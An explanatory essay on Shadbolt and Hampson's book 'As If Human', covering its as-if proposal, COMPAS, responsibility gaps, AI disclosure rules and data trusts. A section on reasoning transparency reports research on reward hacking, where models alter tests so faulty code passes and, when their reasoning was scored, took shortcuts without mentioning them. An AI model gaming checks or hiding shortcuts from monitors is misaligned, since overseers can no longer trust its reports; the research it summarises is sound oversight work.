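# Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson's "As If Human: Ethics and Artificial Intelligence" (2024)

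## What is "As If Human", and what does it propose?

*As If Human: Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a book by Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, and Roger Hampson, an economist who ran a London borough council for sixteen years. Shadbolt and Hampson hold that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are nothing like people, but that people should judge what these systems do by the moral standards they would apply to a person.

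Yale University Press published Shadbolt and Hampson's hardback on 14 May 2024. The American paperback followed in June 2025 and the British one on 12 August. After a preface and an introduction come ten chapters, for which the printed contents list in Shadbolt and Hampson gives these titles and page numbers:

| Chapter | Title | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On As If | 12–42 |
| 2 | What Is an Artificial Intelligence? | 43–66 |
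| 3 | More Than As If? | 67–97 |
| 4 | Morals and Artificial Intelligence | 98–118 |
| 5 | Ethics for the Digital Age | 119–144 |
| 6 | Virtues and Machines | 145–153 |
| 7 | Privacy Now | 154–174 |
| 8 | Respectful Artificial Intelligence | 175–194 |
| 9 | What Next? | 195–207 |
| 10 | Virtuous Artificial Intelligence | 208–228 |

Judging by the chapter titles, the book discusses the nature of machines before it turns to morals. Chapters 1 to 3 take up 86 pages, about two-fifths of the total, and morals become a subject of their own only on page 98. The fullest public account of the book's contents is a review by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas at Austin, and its page references help fill in the outline. Shadbolt and Hampson state their central claim as early as page 19. On page 73, in the chapter "More Than As If?", they ask whether machines will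 ever be conscious and answer "not yet". The reviewer singles out a sentence on page 143, near the end of "Ethics for the Digital Age", as a key to the whole book: "Human values are what protect us from machines, however smart."

The later chapters turn to practice. Privacy and respect get 41 pages in total, which is a lot for a general book on AI ethics but fits Shadbolt and Hampson's years of work on handling public data. "Virtues and Machines" is the shortest chapter, at nine pages, but the last chapter also has virtue in its title. That chapter ends with seven short rules that they call proverbs.

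### The authors

Shadbolt has worked in AI for more than four decades. According to *Nigel Shadbolt* (2023), a profile by the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), he became interested in the subject as an undergraduate at Newcastle and started a doctorate in Edinburgh's Department of AI in 1978. He then took posts at Nottingham, Southampton and Oxford. His research at Oxford has covered tests of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), machine learning that protects privacy, and the accountability of algorithms. When he presented the book in Geneva in October 2024, he described a field that had swung between great enthusiasm and disillusionment, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *As If Human* (2024).

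Shadbolt has also had a career in public data. In 2009 the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, appointed him and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, to open up government departments' information. Their work led to data.gov.uk, a portal to tens of thousands of datasets. In 2012 the two founded the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit company that promotes trust in data. He is still the institute's executive chair, chairs AI@Oxford Research, and is a visiting professor at Southampton, according to the ODI's *Sir Nigel Shadbolt in conversation* (2026), a notice for an event in November 2026. Since 2025 he has also sat on the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister. He is no longer Principal of Jesus College, Oxford, though many older biographies call him that. The college chose the diplomat Lindsay Skoll to take over from 1 August 2026, according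 to the University of Oxford's *Jesus College, Oxford announces the appointment of a new Principal* (2025).

Shadbolt also helped bring philosophers into the subject. He led the original proposal for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and chaired its steering group. Oxford announced the institute in June 2019, as part of a £150 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, and launched it in February 2021, according to the university's Faculty of Philosophy. The institute is part of that faculty, and its first academic team was seven philosophers under John Tasioulas, a specialist in moral and legal philosophy. *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*, a notice from TORCH, the university's humanities research centre, lists face recognition, voter profiling and armed drones among the problems the institute set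 out to tackle. "As If Human" discusses some of the same problems.

Until 1986 Hampson was an academic economist of social policy, later at the University of Kent's Personal Social Services Research Unit, which studies the efficiency of health and social care. He then went into local government. He was a director of social services and a director of housing before he became chief executive of the London Borough of Redbridge, according to the ODI's *Roger Hampson*. He held that post until early 2016, according to Scribe Publications' *Roger Hampson*. He has written on plain language, community care and "reasoning in public life". He also belonged to the Local Public Data Panel, a government advisory group that Shadbolt chaired, and he is a non-executive director of the ODI.

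That background matters to the book. Among the harms that Shadbolt and Hampson discuss, Ethics Unwrapped mentions biased software that helps decide how long offenders spend in prison and which parents lose custody of their children. A director of social services runs a department that deals with families in such custody cases. Hampson's knowledge of what an office owes the people it judges complements Shadbolt's knowledge of how the software works.

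### "The Digital Ape"

Shadbolt and Hampson had already written "The Digital Ape: How to Live (in Peace) with Smart Machines" (2018) together. Its thesis is that humans and their tools have shaped each other for millennia, and that smart machines continue this history rather than break it. According to the summary in *The Digital Ape published today*, from Oxford's Department of Computer Science, they expected no "rebel army" of super-intelligent robots. Humans would stay in control, and their well-being would depend on how they used that control. "We are optimists," they wrote, in a passage that Kirkus Reviews' *The Digital Ape* quotes with approval, and they feared the harm that "natural stupidity" might do over the next fifty years more than anything from artificial intelligence. They did complain that a dozen American businessmen dominated AI through private companies and answered only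 to themselves. Vikram Johri, in *AI and the human factors*, a review for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, agreed that a robot uprising was outlandish but thought Shadbolt and Hampson were too taken with gains in efficiency. Much of the first book carries over into the second, including the insistence that machines are not people, the confidence that humans can stay in charge, and the suspicion of a powerful few who decide in private. But the second book is darker. It warns of a "disastrous and amoral future" that people still have to avert, and offers a moral standard for doing so.

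### The as-if proposal

The first of the proposal's two steps is to deny that AI systems share any of what the abstract calls our "essential human characteristics". The abstract names four: sentience, physical sensation, emotional responsiveness and versatile general intelligence. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel like something, such as pain or pleasure. Physical sensation needs a body with senses. Emotional responsiveness is the capacity to feel something in response to events or to other people's feelings. Versatile general intelligence is the ability to turn one mind to almost any task, and Shadbolt and Hampson are not sure that machines will ever acquire it.

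*As If Human* argues that people should assess an AI system's decisions, products and calls for action as if they came from a human being. A decision might be the refusal of a loan, a product might be a medical report, and a call for action might be a recommendation that a judge keep a defendant in custody. When Shadbolt discussed the book in Oxford in November 2024, the notice in Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* (2024) had "our interactions with AI systems" where the abstract has "products". This small change widens the claim from what a system produces to how it deals with people.

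The abstract opens with a question about facial recognition, which can also illustrate the proposal. Suppose that a police force's software picks a passer-by out of a crowd and officers stop her. The as-if proposal is to ask the same questions we would ask if an officer had picked her out by eye. Was the choice equitable, or do people who look like her get stopped more often for no good reason? Was the stop proportionate to the suspicion? Was it transparent, so that she can find out why it happened? Is anyone accountable for it? Shadbolt and Hampson would readily agree that the software had no prejudice or hunch, but they would still ask all four questions, because in their view it is no defence that a machine made the choice.

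This makes sense of the word "amoral" in their warning. A future would be amoral if decisions about justice, money, health and war passed to systems that nobody thought it sensible to hold to a moral standard, even if none of the machines was wicked.

Shadbolt and Hampson address both the people who build AI and those who live with the results. The Oxford Martin School presented their framework as "basic design principles for building moral machines". They use "moral machine" to mean one that can make moral decisions, or at least take moral considerations into account as it works. The proposal is much harder to apply when building AI than when judging it. Anyone can ask whether a decision would have been acceptable from a human official, but an engineer has to produce a system whose decisions would meet that standard, and the standard does not by itself provide a method for doing so.

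### The moral terms

The book's argument depends mainly on three terms. Moral agency, which a healthy adult has and a thermostat lacks, is the capacity to act for reasons and to be rightly praised or blamed for what one does. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human thoughts or feelings to something that may have none.

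In a sentence on page 19, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, Shadbolt and Hampson write that to preserve accountability, people have to judge what complex algorithms produce "as if they embodied moral agency". They apply the standard that goes with agency, without crediting the algorithm with agency, because they want someone to have to answer for the result. The sentence alone does not settle the harder questions of who must answer and whether it is legitimate to apply that standard to an algorithm.

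The as-if proposal requires no belief about what goes on inside a machine. A person can be certain that a sentencing tool feels nothing and still condemn its sentence as one that no decent judge would pass. This distinguishes the proposal from anthropomorphism, which Shadbolt and Hampson firmly oppose and note that people fall into readily. Owners of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, talk to it as a "she", and some users treat ChatGPT as a friend or even a love interest. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. All of these people hold, or act on, a belief about the machine's inner workings.

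Judging an output as we would judge a person's requires knowing how people judge each other, and moral philosophers have three main accounts of that. Consequentialism holds that an act is right or wrong according to its results. Deontology holds that some acts are duties and others are forbidden, whatever the results. Virtue ethics starts from character and considers what an honest, fair or courageous person would do. In the case of the passer-by, a consequentialist would weigh the crimes that the cameras help to solve against the number of innocent people officers stop. A deontologist might object that the police have no right to scan the faces of people who have done nothing, even if the scans cut crime. A virtue ethicist would ask how a fair-minded officer would treat the woman. Virtue ethics is the hardest of the three to apply to software, which has no character in the ordinary sense,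 and Shadbolt and Hampson mostly reject the idea that machines can be virtuous.

Shadbolt and Hampson observe that human policymakers have long worked with a mixed philosophy that is not purely any one of the three theories, and they do not ask the reader to choose among them. A council that rations home care, for example, will count how many people each pound helps, refuse to break its legal duties to a particular resident however much money that would free, and expect its staff to be kind, even though few councillors could name the theories they are combining.

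If that is how people judge public decisions, then the as-if proposal also applies a mixture of standards to machines. People can then complain about an unfair algorithm without first settling an old philosophical dispute. But a mixture gives no fixed ranking for cases in which good results and firm duties conflict. Human officials settle those cases by judgement and argue about them afterwards.

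Shadbolt and Hampson also do not expect machines to supply a better standard. Some writers have suggested that a sufficiently wise AI might work out moral principles beyond human reach. Shadbolt and Hampson put this "transformative and unexpected new ethics" in the same class as machine consciousness. Neither has happened, and if either ever does, it will be "a long time from now" (p. 73). Until then, people have to judge AI by the morality they already have.

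## Does it make sense to judge a machine as if it were human, and who answers for the harm it does?

According to Ethics Unwrapped, Shadbolt and Hampson argue that AI is only wires, aluminium and silicon carrying organised electrons. But people conceive, design, build and market AI systems, which now do a great deal of good and harm. Shadbolt and Hampson therefore argue that people must judge what the systems produce "as if they embodied moral agency" (p. 19), because otherwise nobody will have to account for it.

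Few readers would dispute the premises, but they are just as true of bridges. People design and sell bridges, and a bad one kills, yet we go straight to the engineers and nobody judges the bridge as if it embodied moral agency. The argument therefore depends mostly on two further claims. The first is that AI systems produce decisions, or things that work like decisions. After a bridge falls, an inquiry asks whether the engineers were competent, but someone refused a mortgage by a bank's software also wants to know whether the refusal was fair. Until recently, only people made decisions of that kind. The second claim is that accountability will lapse unless we keep demanding fairness. This is a plausible prediction about institutions, because a clerk who can say that the computer refused you has little reason to defend the refusal.

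### What "as if human" could mean

People who have discussed the book take its title phrase in at least three ways, and each has different consequences for blame.

The narrowest meaning is that an output, such as a decision, has to meet the standard that a human decision-maker would face, whoever or whatever produced it. The sentence on page 19 supports this meaning, since its subject is "the output of complex algorithms", and so does the abstract, which refers to decisions, products and calls for action. Judging outputs in this way can establish that a prison sentence was unjust, but someone still has to work out whose fault that was.

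"As if human" can also mean that the people behind the machine must answer for it. In his Financial Times review, *Can the AI future work for everyone?*, John Thornhill understands Shadbolt and Hampson to say that we should treat machines "as if humans were attached" and hold them to the same or higher standards of accountability. Shadbolt and Hampson similarly give data professionals "a special obligation" to see that ethical frameworks are applied, and compare them to physicians, who must keep up with good practice (pp. 32–33, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped). On this reading, blame falls on those who build, sell and use the system, and the words "as if" add little because humans really are attached to it.

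The most literal meaning of "as if human" is that we should treat machines as we treat people. In *Should we treat AI as if it's human?*, an episode of the British podcast The Bunker, Chris Jones (2024) asked Shadbolt whether we should treat chatbots less like robots and more like humans, and hold them to similar standards and laws. If so, we could blame the chatbot, and perhaps we would owe it something too. Louise Richardson, the president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, used the similar phrase "treat AI as if it were human" in her endorsement of the book, but she explained it as making AI transparent and accountable to humans, which is a much more modest idea.

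Shadbolt and Hampson can hardly want us to treat machines as people, since they mostly deny that machines can be virtuous. We admire an honest person because she cares about the truth and tells it even when a lie would benefit her, but software that reports accurately doesn't care about the truth. A "moral machine", in their sense, may only take moral considerations into account, as a hospital booking program does when it puts the sickest patients first, and nobody would call that program kind. But the term also covers machines that make moral decisions, which is harder to reconcile with the rest of the book because a machine that makes moral decisions sounds very much like a moral agent. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere have tried to build moral machines, and Shadbolt and Hampson can be interested in this work without believing that the machines have character.

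Shadbolt and Hampson treat Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient as a warning against anthropomorphism, but their reply about wires and silicon is too quick, at least in the reviewer's summary. A brain is only cells and chemicals, and what a thing is made of does not obviously settle whether it can feel. The as-if proposal does not depend on that reply, but Lemoine's case raises another problem for it. He worked at the company that built LaMDA, and fluent conversation still persuaded him that it was sentient. A slogan like "as if human" could encourage the same mistake in people who know far less about these systems.

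### A test case: COMPAS

Shadbolt and Hampson count sentencing software among the tools that have absorbed human bias. COMPAS, which American courts have used, is one of the best documented examples and a good test of their standard, although the application here is not theirs. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders and plan their treatment. The software takes information from a defendant's criminal file and an interview, compares it with data on a similar group, and scores the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10.

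In May 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS recidivism scores from Broward County, Florida. Its reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to court and jail records, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. They treated a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

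| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, out of those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Labelled low risk, out of those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, out of those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Northpointe defended its product with figures like those in the bottom row. A "higher risk" label meant nearly the same thing for both races, so it would not mislead a judge about either. The company said the other error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". ProPublica replied that they matter to defendants, because a black defendant who will not reoffend is about twice as likely as a white one to be wrongly labelled "higher risk".

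*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right because they used different measures, which cannot all be equal across two groups when one reoffends more often than the other.

Some arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *s* the share of those reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The share of harmless people whom the tool wrongly flags is then

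*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

If two groups of 1,000 people contain 500 and 400 future reoffenders, and *s* and *v* are both 60% for each group, the tool flags 300 reoffenders in the first group and 200 (40%) of the 500 people who would not reoffend. In the second group, it flags 240 reoffenders and 160 (27%) of the 600 people who would not. The groups therefore have the same *s* and *v* but different false positive rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in ProPublica's data overstated the reoffending rate, at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting it also changes the figures in the table's bottom row, but has little effect on the error rates that caused the scandal.

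Two months after ProPublica's analysis, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled on the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The report with his scores included a warning that they were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecution cited them anyway. The judge called Loomis "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and he could not check how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him.

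Loomis lost. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote that he could check the answers that went into the score and dispute the result, and that the trial judge would have passed the same sentence without it. But the court ruled that a score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and that judges must give independent reasons for the sentence they impose. Reports must also warn judges about the secrecy, the studies of racial disparity and the lack of any validation study for Wisconsin's population. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that a high score would make a lenient sentence much less likely despite the warnings.

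All this is now a decade old. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. In fiscal year 2025, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections was still using COMPAS to assess people from intake onwards and plan their programmes and supervision, close to the job Northpointe built it for. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) still treats Bradley's cautions as relevant case law.

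If a probation officer, instead of software, told the judge that Loomis was dangerous, and then told his lawyer that the method she used to weigh his record was her employer's secret, few courts would be satisfied. Nor would they be happy to hear that she rated young, unemployed men with early arrests as likely to be violent even if they had never hurt anyone, though Wisconsin's own manual says that COMPAS can do this. Human judgement is opaque too. Bradley remarked that many decisions in criminal justice had rested on a judge's intuition or an officer's habits. But a lawyer can question the officer, and she has to give reasons.

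The human standard helps less with the racial disparity. The same arithmetic would apply to a single officer if someone counted her mistakes by race over thousands of cases, though hardly anyone does. Asking what a decent assessor would do does not tell us which error rates to equalise, but it does suggest that somebody should have to defend the choice, which in this case lay largely with a company. There is also a reason to accept Thornhill's "if not higher", because a flaw in the software affects every court that buys it, while one officer's bad habit affects her own cases.

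The judge is responsible for the sentence, the corrections department for choosing COMPAS in 2012 without first testing it on Wisconsin's offenders, and Northpointe for the tool's design and secrecy. The ruling put most of the burden on the judge. That keeps a human responsible for the sentence, but nobody had to defend the score in open court.

### When nobody was in control

The people responsible for COMPAS are easy to find, but it is harder to say who is responsible for a machine that keeps learning after its makers have sold it. The best-known statement of this problem is in Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Neither Matthias, who wrote twenty years before "As If Human", nor Joanna Bryson, the other critic discussed below, was writing about the book.

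Matthias starts from the principle that we can justly hold someone responsible only for what she can control. This principle suits ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and she accepts responsibility by using it accordingly. The owner of a candle is at fault if it burns down the house, but the manufacturer is at fault if it explodes. This arrangement breaks down with a learning machine, because the machine changes its own rules in use. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to an office building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an expensive meeting. He also imagines a robot dog that learns to save battery by galloping and runs into a child. The owner did not tell the dog to gallop, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors,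 so its makers cannot just promise to remove them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names Robert Sparrow as another philosopher who thinks there may be nobody we can fairly blame in such cases.

If Matthias is right, we can still judge the dog's galloping by human standards and say that no careful person would run like that through a room with a child in it. But we would have nobody to hold responsible, so it would be tempting to blame the dog.

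Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, thinks this makes no sense. In Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), an interview recorded in September 2023, she argues that we hold people responsible through penalties, which work because people dread isolation, disgrace and the loss of money. Dogs and sheep also hate to be cut off from their group. Someone can make a robot say that it dislikes being alone, but the robot does not feel that dread. Engineers can retrain a system that misbehaves, but that is closer to repair than to punishment. Bryson also wants users to see AI as an extension of a corporation's intelligence, not as an entity they could befriend. Bryson and Kime had argued in *Just an Artifact* (2011) that the dangers of AI do not differ in kind from those of other human products, such as factories, advertising and weapons. In her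 view, the owner or operator is responsible for what a machine does, and the manufacturer is responsible if it malfunctions. Matthias thinks learning machines have broken this arrangement.

Her objection defeats any proposal to blame machines as we blame people. It is much weaker against the proposal to judge their outputs, and she agrees with Shadbolt and Hampson that humans should answer for the results. The wording is still a concern, because people who hear "as if they embodied moral agency" may forget the "as if", and companies would gain from the confusion.

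Shadbolt and Hampson could answer both critics with the example of an employer. When a delivery driver knocks someone down at work, a court asks whether he drove as carefully as a reasonable person would. If he did not, his employer usually has to pay, even though the employer wasn't driving. If software were driving instead, the same human standard would determine whether the driving was bad enough to count as a wrong, and the firm that put the software on the road would answer for it. This approach doesn't require anyone to believe that software can be careless or to try to punish it.

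This reply also exposes a weakness in Matthias, who deliberately treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although a party can have one without the other. The lift's manufacturer may be blameless for that half-hour on the 34th floor and still owe the executive an explanation and compensation, since it sold a machine it knew would make mistakes. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. Santoni de Sio (2021) likewise divides the responsibility gap into several gaps, and separates culpability from accountability. But compensation will not satisfy everyone, since the injured child's parents may want to know who did wrong, and possibly nobody did.

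The comparison with an employer also assumes that there is a single employer. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as buying goods or changing files with little supervision, may run on one company's model inside another company's product, under a customer's instructions. California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025 and in force since January 2026, addresses part of this problem. It stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else, such as one of the other companies involved, was at fault. A defendant could therefore still cite the unpredictability of a machine like Matthias's lift to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

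## What must an AI system do to deserve trust and leave people in control?

The book ends with seven proverbs (p. 227), which Ethics Unwrapped lists in full. One is about honesty: "A thing should say what it is and be what it says." Under three others, AI should show people respect, should be transparent and accountable to humans, and is ethical only if it embodies the best human values. The remaining three are about who decides. "Humans have a right to be judged by humans if they so wish", many people should have a part in decisions that affect many people, and vested interests must not settle humanity's future in private.

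Thornhill thinks the rule about involving many people best captures the spirit of the book. The rule fits a complaint he quotes from Shadbolt and Hampson that big corporations didn't consult the public, governments or international agencies before launching a technology that may change civilisation.

Some of these rules are easier to check than others. An inspector can quickly find out whether a chatbot discloses that it is one. It is harder to say whether it embodies the best human values, since people disagree about what those are. But a system can embody a value without caring about anyone, as a ramp beside a flight of steps embodies concern for wheelchair users. A benefits system could embody respect in the same way, by giving claimants time to reply and not making a widow report the same death on five screens. Michael Ignatieff, in an endorsement of Shadbolt and Hampson, presents respect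 as the other half of a bargain in which we treat machines like human beings and "demand they treat us that way too".

None of the seven rules is that people should trust AI. Bryson (2021), in *Two minute statement on Just AI*, gives a reason for leaving that out. She describes trust as a relationship between peers, who choose not to check each other's actions so that everyone has room for mistakes. She argues that people should not give artefacts, governments or corporations that freedom, and should demand transparency from them and accountability from individual humans who have the power to change things. When people say they trust a lift, they mean that somebody competent has inspected it. An AI system could deserve trust in that sense if outsiders can find out what it is and why it does what it does.

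### Saying what it is

"As If Human" says that machines should admit they are not human. This is consistent with the as-if proposal, which advises people on how to judge a machine and does not permit the machine to pass for a person. Judging machines by human standards even supports the demand for honesty. We would condemn a man who let patients believe he was a doctor, so we should also condemn software that lets callers believe it is human.

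A product can follow one of these two ideas without the other. Companies give their assistants names, voices and a friendly manner, which make it easier to forget what the assistants are. A companion app might state on its first screen that it is AI and then tell a lonely user every evening that it missed her. The app has disclosed that it is AI, but it fails to be what it says, because it did not miss her. The second half of the proverb is therefore more demanding. A label would not have helped Lemoine, who already knew that LaMDA was software.

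Firms also have a financial reason not to tell customers they are talking to a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a voice chatbot or a human. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as beginners. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%, apparently because customers thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. People who now use chatbots every day may mind less, but a company with results like these is unlikely to disclose its chatbots voluntarily.

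The European Union has put the first half of the proverb into law. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems used against crime. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The companion app, with its notice on the first screen, would probably comply.

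### A system's account of its own reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the transparency Shadbolt and Hampson want. Developers read this text to check for cheating. In training, a program scores the model's work, and the training reinforces whatever scores well. A model can sometimes score well without doing the job, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a model often writes in its reasoning that it is about to do it.

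Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the scoring also covered the model's written reasoning. According to the report's figures, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions during the run, while words to do with hacking became 61% rarer. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the researchers hid the reasoning from the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so scoring the reasoning probably caused the drop.

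If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A supervisor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would find fewer of them and conclude that the training was going well.

The training penalised a way of writing, and the model wrote that way less often. This could have happened without the model intending to hide anything. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

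But reasoning that nobody has penalised can also leave things out. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped models a hint about the answer to a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it used it, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both models are old now. A more recent worry is that some models can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because a benchmark for this ability did not exist yet.

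A system's account of itself therefore needs checking, as a person's does. A loan officer who says she never considers race may be sincere but wrong, so an investigator would compare her decisions on similar applicants of different races. Software is easier to check because the investigator can submit the same application twice with different postcodes and see whether the answer changes. For the proverb on transparency to mean much, outsiders need enough access to run such tests. They also need to know how the company trained the model, because they can't tell from its stated reasoning alone whether training has removed admissions from it.

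### Control over personal data

Human autonomy is people's ability to make and control the decisions that shape their lives, including decisions about their data. Thornhill writes that Shadbolt and Hampson want better tools for managing personal data. They also want new public institutions, such as data trusts and co-operatives, to act as stewards of the common good.

One existing tool is the personal data store. In Solid, a system that Berners-Lee began at MIT, a person keeps her records in an online "pod", and an app needs her permission to read or add to them. She could share her heart rate with a running app but not with her insurer. Shadbolt's research is closely related. In 2024 the Oxford Martin School listed him as director of its programme on ethical web and data architecture.

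A pod is not much use, though, if the insurer will only sell policies to people who give it access to theirs. *AI and Data Trusts* describes the choices people usually get as "binary, ill-informed consent". Data protection law gives people rights over their data, but using these rights takes effort, and one person acting alone is unlikely to achieve much. A data trust is a body that pools the rights of many people and manages their data under a duty to act in their interest.

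Suppose several thousand people with diabetes authorise a trust to use their rights to obtain, move and erase the records that hospitals and app companies hold about them. The trustees have to act in the members' interest. A drug company that wants the records has to negotiate with the trustees, who can set conditions, charge a fee or refuse. If the company breaks the terms, the trustees can try to withdraw everyone's data at once, which would hurt the company far more than one patient's complaint. Members who want a different policy, perhaps one that allows only charitable research, can move to another trust.

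In a data co-operative, the members own the organisation and vote on its policy. They depend less on a trustee's duty, but some of them have to take part in running the organisation. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, compares trusts and co-operatives with two other collective schemes, data unions and decentralised autonomous organisations. All four build on individual rights but treat data as a form of collective value and direct the benefits to their members.

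Shadbolt's institute, the ODI, ran three early pilots of data trusts in 2018 and 2019 with British government funding. In Greenwich, it worked with the borough and the Greater London Authority on data about parking spaces and the heating in a block of council housing. The other two pilots dealt with the illegal wildlife trade and food waste. The ODI found a lot of interest in data trusts, but none of the pilots produced a working trust. Lawyers who advised on the pilots thought trust law was a poor fit, partly because it deals with property and data is not clearly property.

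A more famous attempt in Toronto went worse. In 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, was planning a waterfront district full of sensors and proposed an independent trust to control the data. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy expert advising the company, resigned because the trust could not have forced other firms to strip out people's identities as they collected data. In October 2019 Sidewalk and the public agency in charge of the site agreed to drop the trust. Sidewalk abandoned the whole district the following May, citing economic uncertainty.

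Work on data trusts has continued on a small scale. The Data Trusts Initiative, a research and funding programme, supported three real-world pilots in its first 18 months, according to *AI needs to serve people, science, and society* (2024). Bennett School of Public Policy (2021) points to the Silicon Valley Regional Data Trust, which the University of California operates with several school districts. Shadbolt also worked with Stein, Vizgirda, Van Kleek and colleagues on "You are you and the app. There's nobody else." (2023), a study of data institutions that platform workers might design for themselves.

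The main obstacle to data trusts may be a lack of bargaining power. A company will negotiate with a trust only if it would miss the trust's data, and few people will bother to join until companies negotiate. The public institutions that Shadbolt and Hampson call for could help, because a government or a health service can enrol a large population from the start. But members would then have to trust the government, and distrust of the government is one reason some people would join a data trust.

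### The right to a human judge

A right to a human judge is harder to justify if judges disagree as much as research suggests. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 invented cases. They unanimously chose prison in only 3 cases. The average sentence was about seven years, and two judges picked at random differed on the same case by almost four years on average.

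Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether software would do better at a narrower task. After an arrest in New York City, a judge may have to decide whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. Under state law at the time, the judge was supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers had records of about 758,000 such decisions from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, without using race.

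Testing the algorithm was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if free. But New York assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to choose the riskiest to jail as well, until the total share jailed matched that of a stricter judge. Because these defendants had all been released, the researchers knew how they had behaved and could compare the algorithm's extra detentions with the stricter judge's.

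In a simulation for the whole city, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% compared with the judges' decisions while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. The judges had released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those then failed to appear. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges' usual decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that many of their departures from habit were noise.

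Giving a judge the software as an adviser does not necessarily capture these gains. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Some tools, however, do worse than judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomised trial in which judges saw a risk score in some bail cases and not in others. Seeing the score did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and the score or a large language model deciding alone did worse than the judges. New York's result therefore applies to one well-built algorithm with a great deal of local data, and can't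 be assumed to hold for any product a court might buy.

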